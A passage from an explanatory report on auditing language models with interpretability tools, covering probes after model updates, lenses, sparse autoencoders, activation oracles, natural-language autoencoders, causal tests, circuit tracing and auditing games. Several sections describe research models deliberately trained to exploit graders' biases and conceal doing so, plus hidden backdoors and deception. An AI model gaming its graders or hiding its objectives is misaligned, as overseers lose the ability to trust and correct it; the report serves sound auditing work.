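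Tatsat and Shater also set the probe's most influential features to zero. On GPT-OSS, removing ten features changed the probe's prediction in four of ten steps. They acknowledge that this tests what the probe relies on, not what causes the model to call a tool. Finding the cause requires a causal test, in which someone changes the activations while the model runs and checks whether it acts differently.

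*Interpretability*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, raises a similar problem for deception. A probe meant to detect what the model believes may instead track what the model expects the user to believe. A probe that tracks a reliable correlate of the property may be good enough if a flag only triggers a review, but not if the assurer wants to claim that a lending model ignores ethnicity or that a chatbot has no hidden goal.

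### Revalidating a probe after an update

A probe is trained on the activations of one version of a model, and an update can change those activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four properties on two small models, then updated the models in 12 ways without changing the probes. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of tests. Fine-tuning lowered it by that much in 43% to 54% of tests, and to below 0.70 in about one test in seven. Probes for personal data degraded most often.

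The updated models usually still contained the information but represented it differently. When Duan trained new probes on a sample of these models, the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Another repair needs no new labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new versions and fitted a formula that converts the new activations back into the old form. This worked in all 111 tests that needed a repair, but it requires someone to have kept the old model or its activations.

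A probe can fail seriously after a model update even if its AUROC barely changes. If the update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and so does the AUROC, but more innocent prompts cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of innocent prompts and then applied 16 public model updates. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while no AUROC in the main tests moved by more than 0.0058. In the example of a million conversations, that rate would produce about 151,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of the flags would be right even if the probe caught every real case.

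To fix this, a developer can keep a set of innocent prompts, run them through the updated model and reset the threshold so that the probe again flags 1% of them. This brought the false positive rate back to its target in the nine tests for which Shire and Kim report the result. Converting the activations, as Duan did, was not enough to restore the rate. With one of the two conversion methods, the AUROC held up but the false positive rate differed from its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. A developer who repairs a probe by converting activations therefore still needs to check the threshold.

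Resetting the threshold works only if the stored prompts resemble current traffic. Because all of these prompts are innocent, they can't be used to test whether the probe still catches real cases. For that test, the developer should keep labelled examples of the property from the original training and run them again on the new version. After any fine-tuning, an auditor should ask for the false-positive rate and the detection rate, both measured on the updated model at the threshold in use.

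## How can activations be translated into words?

A probe tests for one thing that somebody chose in advance. A bank's probe for investment advice will not reveal that the chatbot has begun to treat customers with foreign names as beginners. Other tools translate an activation into words, so an auditor can find something they had not thought to look for. The words may be a ranked list of tokens, a set of labelled concepts or several paragraphs of prose. The tools with the most readable output also have the most scope to produce details that are not in the activation.

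### The logit lens

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, takes the model's final step, the one that scores every possible next token, and applies it to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did not exist. ("Logits" are the raw scores.) In symbols,

$$\text{lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_l))$$

where $h_l$ is the activation after layer $l$, norm rescales it, $W_U$ holds the weights that produce one score per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose an auditor runs "The bank refused the loan because" through a 50-layer model and applies the lens to "because" at layer 35. The top of the list might be "credit", "debt" and "income", which would suggest that the model is already leaning towards a financial reason.

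This works fairly well in the last few layers, where activations are close to the form that the final step takes as input. Earlier layers store information differently, so the list is often nonsense. The tuned lens is meant to fix this with a separate conversion for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) found that the tuned lens tends to show the model's answer too early, skipping the intermediate steps. That makes it less useful to an auditor, who can already read the answer and wants to see the steps before it.

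Their own version, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates what an activation tends to make the model say, now or later. For 1,000 prompts, they calculated how a small change in the activation at layer $l$ would alter the final-layer activations for that token and the ones after it. The average of these calculations is a matrix $J_l$, and the formula becomes

$$\text{lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l)).$$

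The logit lens is the special case in which $J_l$ leaves the activation unchanged. Averaging over many prompts matters because using a single prompt would confuse the words an activation generally promotes with how the model happens to use it in that prompt.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", it lists 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers.

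Both lenses can list only single tokens. A prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack a model, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the auditor has to connect the two. The list also doesn't show how its words are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a model that is counting a spider's legs or from one that has just read about eight spiders. Even the J-lens produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues could not make sense of some of the lists from later layers.

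### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has a vocabulary of its own, which it learns from the model's activations. It rewrites each activation as

$$h \approx \hat{h} = b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a direction (a list of numbers as long as the activation) and $a_i \ge 0$ is the strength of that direction in this activation. The directions stay the same after training, while a small network computes new strengths for every activation. There are usually many more directions than numbers in the activation, but only a few have a strength above zero at any one time.

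In the standard version, training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

with every direction kept at length 1. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second charges for every bit of strength used, at a price $\lambda$, which pushes the network to get by with few directions.

In this example, the activation is $(1.9, 1.6, 0.1)$, $b = (0.1, 0, 0)$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. The autoencoder has four directions: "loans" $(1, 0, 0)$, "lateness" $(0, 1, 0)$, "neighbourhood" $(0, 0, 1)$ and "missed loan payments" $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Here are three ways to rewrite the activation.

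| Directions and strengths | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans 1.8, lateness 1.6, neighbourhood 0.1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Loans 0.6, missed loan payments 2, neighbourhood 0.1 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Loans 0.6, missed loan payments 2 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

The last row has the lowest total, so training favours it, but it is also the only row that omits the neighbourhood. The activation contained a faint trace of the neighbourhood, but recording it would have added 0.02 to the total and reduced it by only 0.01. The output therefore cannot support a claim that the model ignores where people live.

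The autoencoder's output is numerical, so each direction still needs a label in words. Usually a program runs a large body of text through the model and collects the passages that activate a given direction most strongly. It then asks a language model what these passages have in common and uses the answer as the label. The labelling model sees only the strongest examples and tends to pick a description broad enough to cover them all. For example, it might label a direction that responds only to a third missed mortgage payment "financial difficulty". That label is true of every example, but an auditor who trusts it will think the direction responds to financial difficulty in general. A second language model can test a label by using it to predict which new passages will activate the direction. If the label is too broad, the second model will predict too many passages.

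Some concepts have no direction, often because they were rare in the text used to train the autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found this when studying a model that was secretly trained to exploit the known biases of the systems that grade chatbots. Their sparse autoencoder, trained on general text, had a direction for chocolate in recipes, one of the model's odd habits, but none for exploiting a grader's biases, which was the reason for the habit.

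### Activation oracles

Activation-to-text tools produce ordinary sentences. An activation oracle answers questions about activations, and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. The auditor runs the original model on some text and records its activations. The auditor then writes a question for the oracle, such as "What does the assistant know about this user?", with one placeholder token for each recorded activation. As the oracle processes the placeholder, a program adds the recorded activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at an early layer, scaled to the same size:

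$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about hidden instructions that shape the model's behaviour, for example "What is the assistant's tone?"
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded ones

The last kind needs no labels, so almost any text will do, and adding it improved the oracles on most tests.

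The correct answers used to train an oracle come from the text that produced the activations. The oracle may therefore learn to reconstruct that text and answer from it, as anyone with the transcript could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate, because a correct answer may reveal nothing beyond that text.

To get round the problem, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people. They then gave a model only the sentence "My name is" followed by one of the names, and asked the oracle for that person's favourite food or sport. The answer was not in the text, so the oracle had to get it from what the model had learned. Oracles for three public models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. So oracles can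 do more than text inversion, although most of these answers were wrong. The fine-tuned models may have caused some of the errors, because they had not learned the biographies reliably. They answered over 80% of open questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

An oracle will usually give an answer even when it has little evidence, because it was not trained to express doubt. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, simply rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction. In one case, the researchers asked an oracle why a model had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks as it did, and the oracle offered a theory about memorable brand names.

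The question can also suggest the answer. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can easily guess "yes". A sensible check is to ask about several nationalities, including some that nobody suspects, and see how often the oracle says yes.

### Natural-language autoencoders

A natural-language autoencoder gets no question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, built it from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average squared error,

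$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2,$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$, and 1 if it is perfect.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so both copies first learned from examples. To make these, Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the features that a language model would probably use to predict what came next. After this stage, the FVE was usually 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation, while the reconstructor kept learning too. The finished tools reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

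This procedure doesn't reward descriptions for being true. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, and in some early runs without the example summaries, the text did become garbled while the FVE kept rising. To test the finished tools, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

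The example summaries are a weaker point. Opus was instructed to focus on what a model must be "thinking about", and the verbaliser kept the style of the summaries throughout its later training. The researchers accept that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. When a description sounds like introspection, that tone may come partly from Opus's summaries.

An editing experiment gives better evidence that descriptions can capture something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the edit changed the rhyme as intended, though some of the resulting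 lines were odd.

The tool has also revealed things that nobody was looking for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written in English. The descriptions kept referring to Russian long before the reply began, as if the user were a Russian speaker. These references led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. It is hard to think of a question they could have asked an oracle that would have led them to this data.

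The descriptions contain many false statements. When describing a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Statements about a text's theme were right more often than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, so more of the same training is unlikely to lower it.

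These checks covered only statements about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. A statement about the model, such as "the model suspects a trick", can't be checked this way. If a description mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls it "implausible" rather than false, because the model might, however improbably, have been computing something about dogs. Anthropic was less careful when it subtitled its announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

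### What can be put into words

Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to study how much of its internal content a model can report. They took the idea from global workspace theory, which holds that people become aware of information when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. They asked whether language models have a part that does the same job, and took no position on whether models experience anything.

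In Claude models they found one in the middle layers, from a little over a third of the way through until shortly before the end. About 25 J-lens words are typically active there at any one token. Together, these words account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

This small part has a surprisingly large effect on the model's answers. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and then name it. The researchers split the model's representation of each item into the portion that J-lens words could express, about 6% to 7% of its variance, and the rest. Swapping the small portion for that of another item put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the rest. Silent reasoning also depends on the small portion. When "spider" was swapped for "ant", the model answered that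 the animal that spins webs has six legs.

Other processing continues without it. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and "Victor Hugo" when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Models also broke lines of text at about the right width without any numbers appearing in the lens. The numbers did appear when the models were asked how long a line was.

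This makes a missing word hard for an assurer to interpret. Suppose a lender uses a language model to sort applications, and the model has learned from thousands of past decisions to mark down those from certain neighbourhoods. If that habit works more like the line breaks than like the spider, as it may, the lens would show no trace of it. Gurnee and colleagues warn similarly about bad behaviour that has become automatic with practice. As with probes, a word that does appear may not be in use. "Spanish" was in the lists about equally often whether or not swapping it changed the answer.

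Some of the other 90% of an activation may still be translatable into words. The J-lens is limited to single tokens, while a natural-language autoencoder can use whole phrases and rebuilds far more of the variance. However, variance is a poor guide to importance. An autoencoder with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% unexplained, and in the naming experiment a much smaller share of a concept's representation decided the answer, though the comparison is rough because the two percentages measure different things. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suspect that models hold some information they cannot express at all. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger for trained-in behaviour, which mechanistic methods might detect even if the model cannot describe it.

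Most of the evidence for a workspace comes from large Claude models. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether small models have an equally rich workspace, or have one at all.

### Access, cost and choice of tool

All these tools need activations, so an assurer with only black-box access can't use them. Building a logit lens also requires the weights of the model's final step, and building a J-lens requires gradients. Both activation-to-text tools start from a copy of the model, so building one in practice requires white-box access or a developer willing to do the training.

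| Tool | What the auditor gets | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens and J-lens | Ranked list of tokens | Very low; the J-lens needs a one-off calculation over about 1,000 prompts | Unreadable lists in early layers; concepts without a one-token name |
| Sparse autoencoder | Labelled directions with strengths | Expensive to train and label, cheap to run | Labels that are too broad; concepts with no direction |
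| Activation oracle | Answer to a question | 10 hours on one H100 chip for a model with 8 billion weights; 90 hours on one H200 for 70 billion | Confident guesses, often prompted by the question |
| Natural-language autoencoder | Several short passages per token | About 580 H100 hours for a model with 27 billion weights, not counting the first stage; slow to run | Fluent descriptions with invented details |

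Compute requirements matter most for long transcripts. A natural-language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this about the practical limit. Auditors of longer transcripts have to choose which parts to examine, and they can miss the one that matters. The J-lens takes little enough compute to run over the whole transcript first, so auditors need the autoencoder only where the J-lens lists look odd.

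The choice of layer can also determine what an auditor finds. For the model that exploited its graders' biases, an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle produced descriptions that mentioned those biases. Descriptions from autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through the model included specific habits but not the idea behind them. An assurer who receives descriptions from a developer should ask which layer they came from, how the developer chose the tokens and what FVE the tool reached.

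An assurer can gain some experience on public models without training anything. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that people can try the tool on the website Neuronpedia. For a closed model, the developer has to supply both the tool and the activations.

Even an accurate description rarely identifies what caused an answer. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether an oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder helped an AI agent predict which edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. None did. The outputs nearly always mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour, but when an edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the connection in only 0.6% of cases.

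## How can an auditor check that an internal explanation is true?

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to sort short descriptions of patients into urgent and routine cases, and an analyst reports that a group of the model's components detects the signs of a heart attack. This explanation may be false even if it is clear and fits every example, because people can find a sensible story in almost any set of numbers. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which automatic labelling found plausible concepts even in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) calls compelling accounts that fail under scrutiny "explanation theater".

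An auditor should treat a readable explanation as a hypothesis and ask what it predicts. For example, if certain components of a model recognise heart attacks, disabling them should make the model miss heart attacks but still handle broken ankles as well as before. The auditor can test this by changing those components' activations while the model runs.

### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation removes something. The analyst sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measures how much worse the model does. To remove a single direction $d$ of length 1 from an activation $h$, the analyst subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along it:

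$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d.$$

Removing the component of $h = (2, 1)$ along $d = (1, 0)$ leaves $(0, 1)$. If performance then drops, this suggests that the model needed the component. But zero may be a value that the component never takes in ordinary use, and the model may fail only because its later layers receive unusual input. If performance doesn't drop, the model may still normally use the component. Lan and colleagues point to networks with redundant pathways, which take over when an analyst disables the usual one.

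Steering adds a direction $d$ to the activation $h$, giving $h' = h + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 3$, the same activation becomes $(5, 1)$. If $d$ represents heart attacks, steering should make the model call a sprained wrist urgent. (Auditors also use steering for a separate purpose, to bring out hidden behaviour.) A predicted change in behaviour does not prove that the analyst found the right direction. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which changing the expected direction altered the model's behaviour as predicted, but so did changing a direction at right angles to it.

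Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. In the hospital's case, it takes three runs:

1. The model reads a "clean" description: pressure in the chest and pain down the left arm.
2. It reads a "corrupted" one: itching on the chest and a rash down the left arm.
3. It reads the corrupted description again, but the analyst replaces one component's activation with the one from the clean run.

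In each run, the analyst records the answer margin, which is the model's raw score for "urgent" minus its raw score for "routine". The recovery is then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}.$$

If the margins are 3.0 for the clean run, −1.0 for the corrupted run and 1.0 for the patched run, the recovery is $(1.0 + 1.0)/(3.0 + 1.0) = 0.5$, so the patch restored half of the difference between the two descriptions. A value of 0 means the patch restored none of the difference, and 1 means it restored all of it. Values for different components need not add up to 1, since two components that carry the same information may each restore most of the difference. *MechRL* (2026) uses a similar scale for whole groups of components. The score is 0 when the analyst has cut every connection and 1 when the group's predictions match the full model's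 perfectly.

The choice of measure can determine the result. Lan and colleagues describe an imaginary audit of a hospital study much like this one. The auditors reproduce the main results, but notice that the researchers measured success only by the probability of "urgent". Suppose a patch raises that probability from 10% to 20%, and the probability of "routine" from 20% to 40%, at the expense of other words. The probability of "urgent" has doubled, but "routine" is still twice as likely, so the margin between the two answers has not changed. When the imaginary auditors recalculate using the margin, they find that several supposedly important components have a negligible or negative effect, and they reject the study for clinical use.

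### Controls

A recovery of 0.5 means little until the auditor knows what a random component would score. If the analyst picked one component in advance, it has a 1 in 20 chance of beating 19 random ones of the same kind by luck. That figure does not hold if the analyst tested every component and reported the best. GPT-2 small, which is often used in such studies, has 144 attention heads (components that move information between tokens), and the best of 144 will often score well by luck. An analyst who selects a component this way has to test it again on fresh prompts.

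Another control is to run the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) did this with models that plan delivery routes. Disturbing the input that an attribution method ranked highest flipped 47% of one trained model's decisions, but it also flipped 27% of the random copy's. The drop in the chosen option's log-probability distinguished the two much better, at 6.18 for the trained model and only 0.01 for the random copy, where the options were presumably close to a tie.

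An auditor can reword the prompts to test whether the finding depends on phrasing. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) discusses a well-known study of how GPT-2 works out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Which attention heads appear necessary can depend on whether the analyst makes the corrupted prompt by swapping the names or by changing the sentence pattern.

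Sheng and Fu also found that tie-breaking could make their own comparisons misleading. They trained models to predict the next step of a logical proof and compared the ten most important attention heads in two versions. The overlap was high when the software broke ties in a fixed order, but fell sharply when it broke them at random. A fixed order can favour the same heads in both models, whatever those heads do.

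Finally, the analyst should set the threshold for success before seeing the results. A recovery of 0.5 passes a threshold of 0.4 but fails one of 0.6, so an analyst who sets the threshold afterwards can reach either conclusion.

### Tracing a chain of steps

Patching shows that a component matters, but an auditor may want to know the steps that led to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced a way to draw those steps as an attribution graph.

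Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token. The researchers train a more readable substitute for the MLPs, a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses only a few of its many directions, or features, at a time, but it predicts what the MLPs will do with an activation instead of rewriting it:

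$$\hat{y}_l = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{l' \to l}\, a_{l'}$$

where $\hat{y}_l$ is the predicted output of the MLP at layer $l$, $a_{l'}$ holds the strengths of the features at layer $l'$, and $W_{l' \to l}$ sets how those features contribute to layer $l$. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

To study one prompt, the researchers keep the original model's attention patterns fixed and add an error term wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's, so the final answer matches exactly. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible answers. Each arrow shows how much one node directly contributes to another, calculated as the first node's strength times a weight that is fixed for that prompt. People then remove minor nodes, label the rest and group similar ones.

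In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut to "Austin" that skips the Texas features.

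### What the graph leaves out

Nobody can read the error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the graph depends on them. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from readable nodes, with more weight on the nodes that matter most to the answer. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the input tokens to the answer entirely through readable nodes.

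In one of their example graphs, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the answer came from error terms. The replacement score is lower because gaps accumulate from step to step. If 80% of the influence is readable at each step, only 64% is readable after two steps.

Simplifying the graph lowers its completeness further. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, which fell to 0.70 when the graph was cut to 55 nodes and to 0.58 at 27 nodes. The diagrams that readers usually see are simpler still, and Ameisen and colleagues do not score them because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting parts. An assurer who receives such a diagram with a coverage score should ask which graph the score describes.

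The graphs show what information attention moves from one token to another, but not why attention moves it there, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. The scores do not count this gap, so a graph could score well and still omit the step that an auditor cares about. For example, when Haiku was asked in which year the Second World War ended, it chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the "B" in its answer to the "B" in the question, but did not show how the model knew that this option was right.

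Unusual prompts are even harder to explain. When the researchers used scrambled spelling to ask for malware, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes over the scrambled words were error terms, so they could not trace the refusal to its source. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as success cases.

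### Testing the graph against the original model

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers test it by changing features in the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the features for naming a capital hardly changed, as the graph predicted. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a model that relied only on the shortcut would have kept answering "Austin".

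Not every prediction holds. The graph for 36 + 59 has separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit, which seems to confirm the explanation. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse many layers later. An auditor can therefore trust a broad claim, such as that the model identifies the state first, more than the strength of any single arrow.

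Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them, which is good practice. But they typically tried each change over several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect, so the results look stronger than they would in an ordinary test. Some agreement between the graph's predictions and the measured effects is also automatic, because the procedure holds the earlier layers at the values the graph predicts. Measuring the effect on the model's answer avoids this second problem, and Lindsey and colleagues consider it the most important check.

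*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that matching behaviour cannot show an explanation is true, because two different mechanisms may produce the same outputs in every test. This is true, but interventions help rule out some mechanisms by comparing them in situations that ordinary prompts never create. The transcoder's design gives a more specific reason for doubt. One feature can write to every later layer, so the substitute may do in one step what the original does in several. Ameisen and colleagues saw this with a prompt about Copenhagen, where a chain of seven features in a layer-by-layer version collapsed into the first layer.

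### Work since 2025

Several of these gaps have narrowed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia. Free software such as *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, lets outsiders build graphs for public models and test them with interventions. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied the method to image generation, replacing all 32 MLPs in a model, and found that its pictures kept their composition but differed in fine details.

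Researchers have also begun to set conditions that an explanation must meet. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a study by Hanna and Ameisen of whether models plan their rhymes. They count a model as planning only if it represents the rhyming word before writing it and that representation affects which word it writes.

Coverage is still partial. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average replacement score of 0.617 and completeness of 0.902 over 100 prompts on Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with public weights. These scores can also make a method look better than it is. Of the four transcoders the paper compares, the one that reproduced the original model's MLP outputs least accurately had the second-best replacement score, because it used more features per token and so had more readable paths. Reports should give the number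 of active features with any coverage score.

### The June 2026 proposal

Lan and colleagues want the field to agree on how to audit findings like these. They begin with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper found that both accounts were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed.

Their main proposal is a public platform where researchers would keep reviewing findings after publication. Reviewers would post failed replications, partial results and small corrections, which now tend to get lost in forum threads and chat servers. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines and update those guidelines over time. Software would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on and alert people following the claim if any of these proved wrong.

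The proposal includes grades for one kind of claim, that an analyst has found a minimal circuit. This is a group of components $C$ that performs a task and contains nothing superfluous. If $D(C)$ measures how far the group's behaviour differs from the full model's, then removing any component $k$ should make the difference larger:

$$D(C \setminus \{k\}) > D(C) \quad \text{for every } k \in C.$$

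Lan and colleagues illustrate how software could combine the evidence, such as the circuit's size and the drop in performance when the analyst removes each connection, into a score between 0 and 1. The software would then convert the score into a grade from A to E, with cut-offs from 0.95 down to 0.60. Boards should not read an A as an overall grade for truth. It would mean that few of the circuit's connections could be removed without lowering performance, and another circuit might fit the evidence equally well.

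Their checklist is closer to practical use. They had a language model look for ten things in a toy explanation of the GPT-2 circuit that works out who receives something.

| Item | What would satisfy it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The text claims a minimal or sparse circuit | Pass |
| Sufficiency | The circuit performs the task without the rest | Pass |
| Necessity | Performance falls without the circuit | Pass |
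| Size | The circuit is a small part of the model | Pass |
| Robustness | The result holds on fresh or different data | Pass |
| Selection | The examples are not cherry-picked | Pass |
| Causal validation | The researchers used patching or ablation | Pass |
| Sanity checks | The researchers compared the result with a null baseline | Pass |
| Repetition | Runs from several random starting points agree | Fail |
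| Ties | The researchers explored equally good choices when removing components | Fail |

A check like this takes minutes and needs no access to the model. It would catch missing controls, including the tie-breaking problem that Sheng and Fu found. But it covers only what the researchers wrote, so a badly run control can still pass. The hypothetical hospital study would have passed on causal validation because its researchers used patching, and none of the ten items concerns the choice of measure. Finding the problem with the measure took a longer audit, which is also part of the proposal. For that audit, auditors need the model, code, prompts and random seeds so that they can reproduce some of the results.

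Unstated assumptions are another gap. A patching result identifies a mechanism only if, for example, the patch did not activate some other pathway that is normally dormant. Lin and Liu want every paper that makes a causal claim to name its assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if they failed. They found no section devoted to such assumptions in ten papers and report the same for a further 30, though the evidence from those 30 is weak because the coders saw only basic details such as titles and abstracts. The demand is reasonable and would take researchers little work.

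It is less clear who would apply any of this. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet gathered users for the platform, and they leave open who would govern and enforce the guidelines. Volunteers can rerun a study of a public model, but they cannot obtain a closed model's weights, so that work would fall to the developer's internal auditors or to outside evaluators with white-box access. Continuous review also has no end date, so an assurer with a release vote in two weeks has to judge the evidence available by then. Lan and colleagues advise against trusting an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

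### What a non-specialist can demand

A board member who can't judge whether an analyst chose the right layer can still compare a prediction with a result, so the board could ask for a sealed test. A second analyst prepares 20 interventions, some of them on random components, and uses trial runs to ensure that exactly ten change the model's answer. The first analyst, who has not seen the trials, writes down which ten will change it. Someone guessing would classify 16 or more of the 20 correctly only about 1% of the time.

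If there is no time for such a test, a non-specialist can still ask:

- What result would have shown the explanation to be wrong, and did the analyst write it down before the test?
- Did the analyst change the model that customers use, or only a more readable substitute?
- What happened when the analyst did the same thing to random components?
- How many prompts did the analyst try, who chose and worded them, and how often did the explanation fail?
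- How much of the computation does the explanation leave out, and does that figure apply to the diagram in the report or to a larger graph behind it?
- Has anyone repeated the result without the analyst's help?

An analyst who has done these checks can answer each question in a sentence or two. "We did not check" is acceptable if the finding only suggests where to look next, but not if a release decision depends on it.

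## Do the tools help auditors find hidden problems?

An explanation can be true and still be no use to an auditor. If a tool reports that a chatbot represents "loan" while it answers a question about a loan, the report is correct, but the auditor could have learned as much from the question. What matters in practice is whether auditors who have the tool find more problems than auditors who don't. Researchers call the difference uplift:

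$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{problem found} \mid \text{tool}) - P(\text{problem found} \mid \text{no tool}).$$

Researchers need models with known problems to measure whether the tools help auditors find them. When an auditor finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, the tool may be poor or there may be no problem to find.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first large game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit its graders' biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that examined the model found the hidden objective.

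This was encouraging, but four teams are too few to establish which tools made the difference, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. The model also had a hidden problem, so the game could not measure how often the same methods would report a problem in a model that has none.

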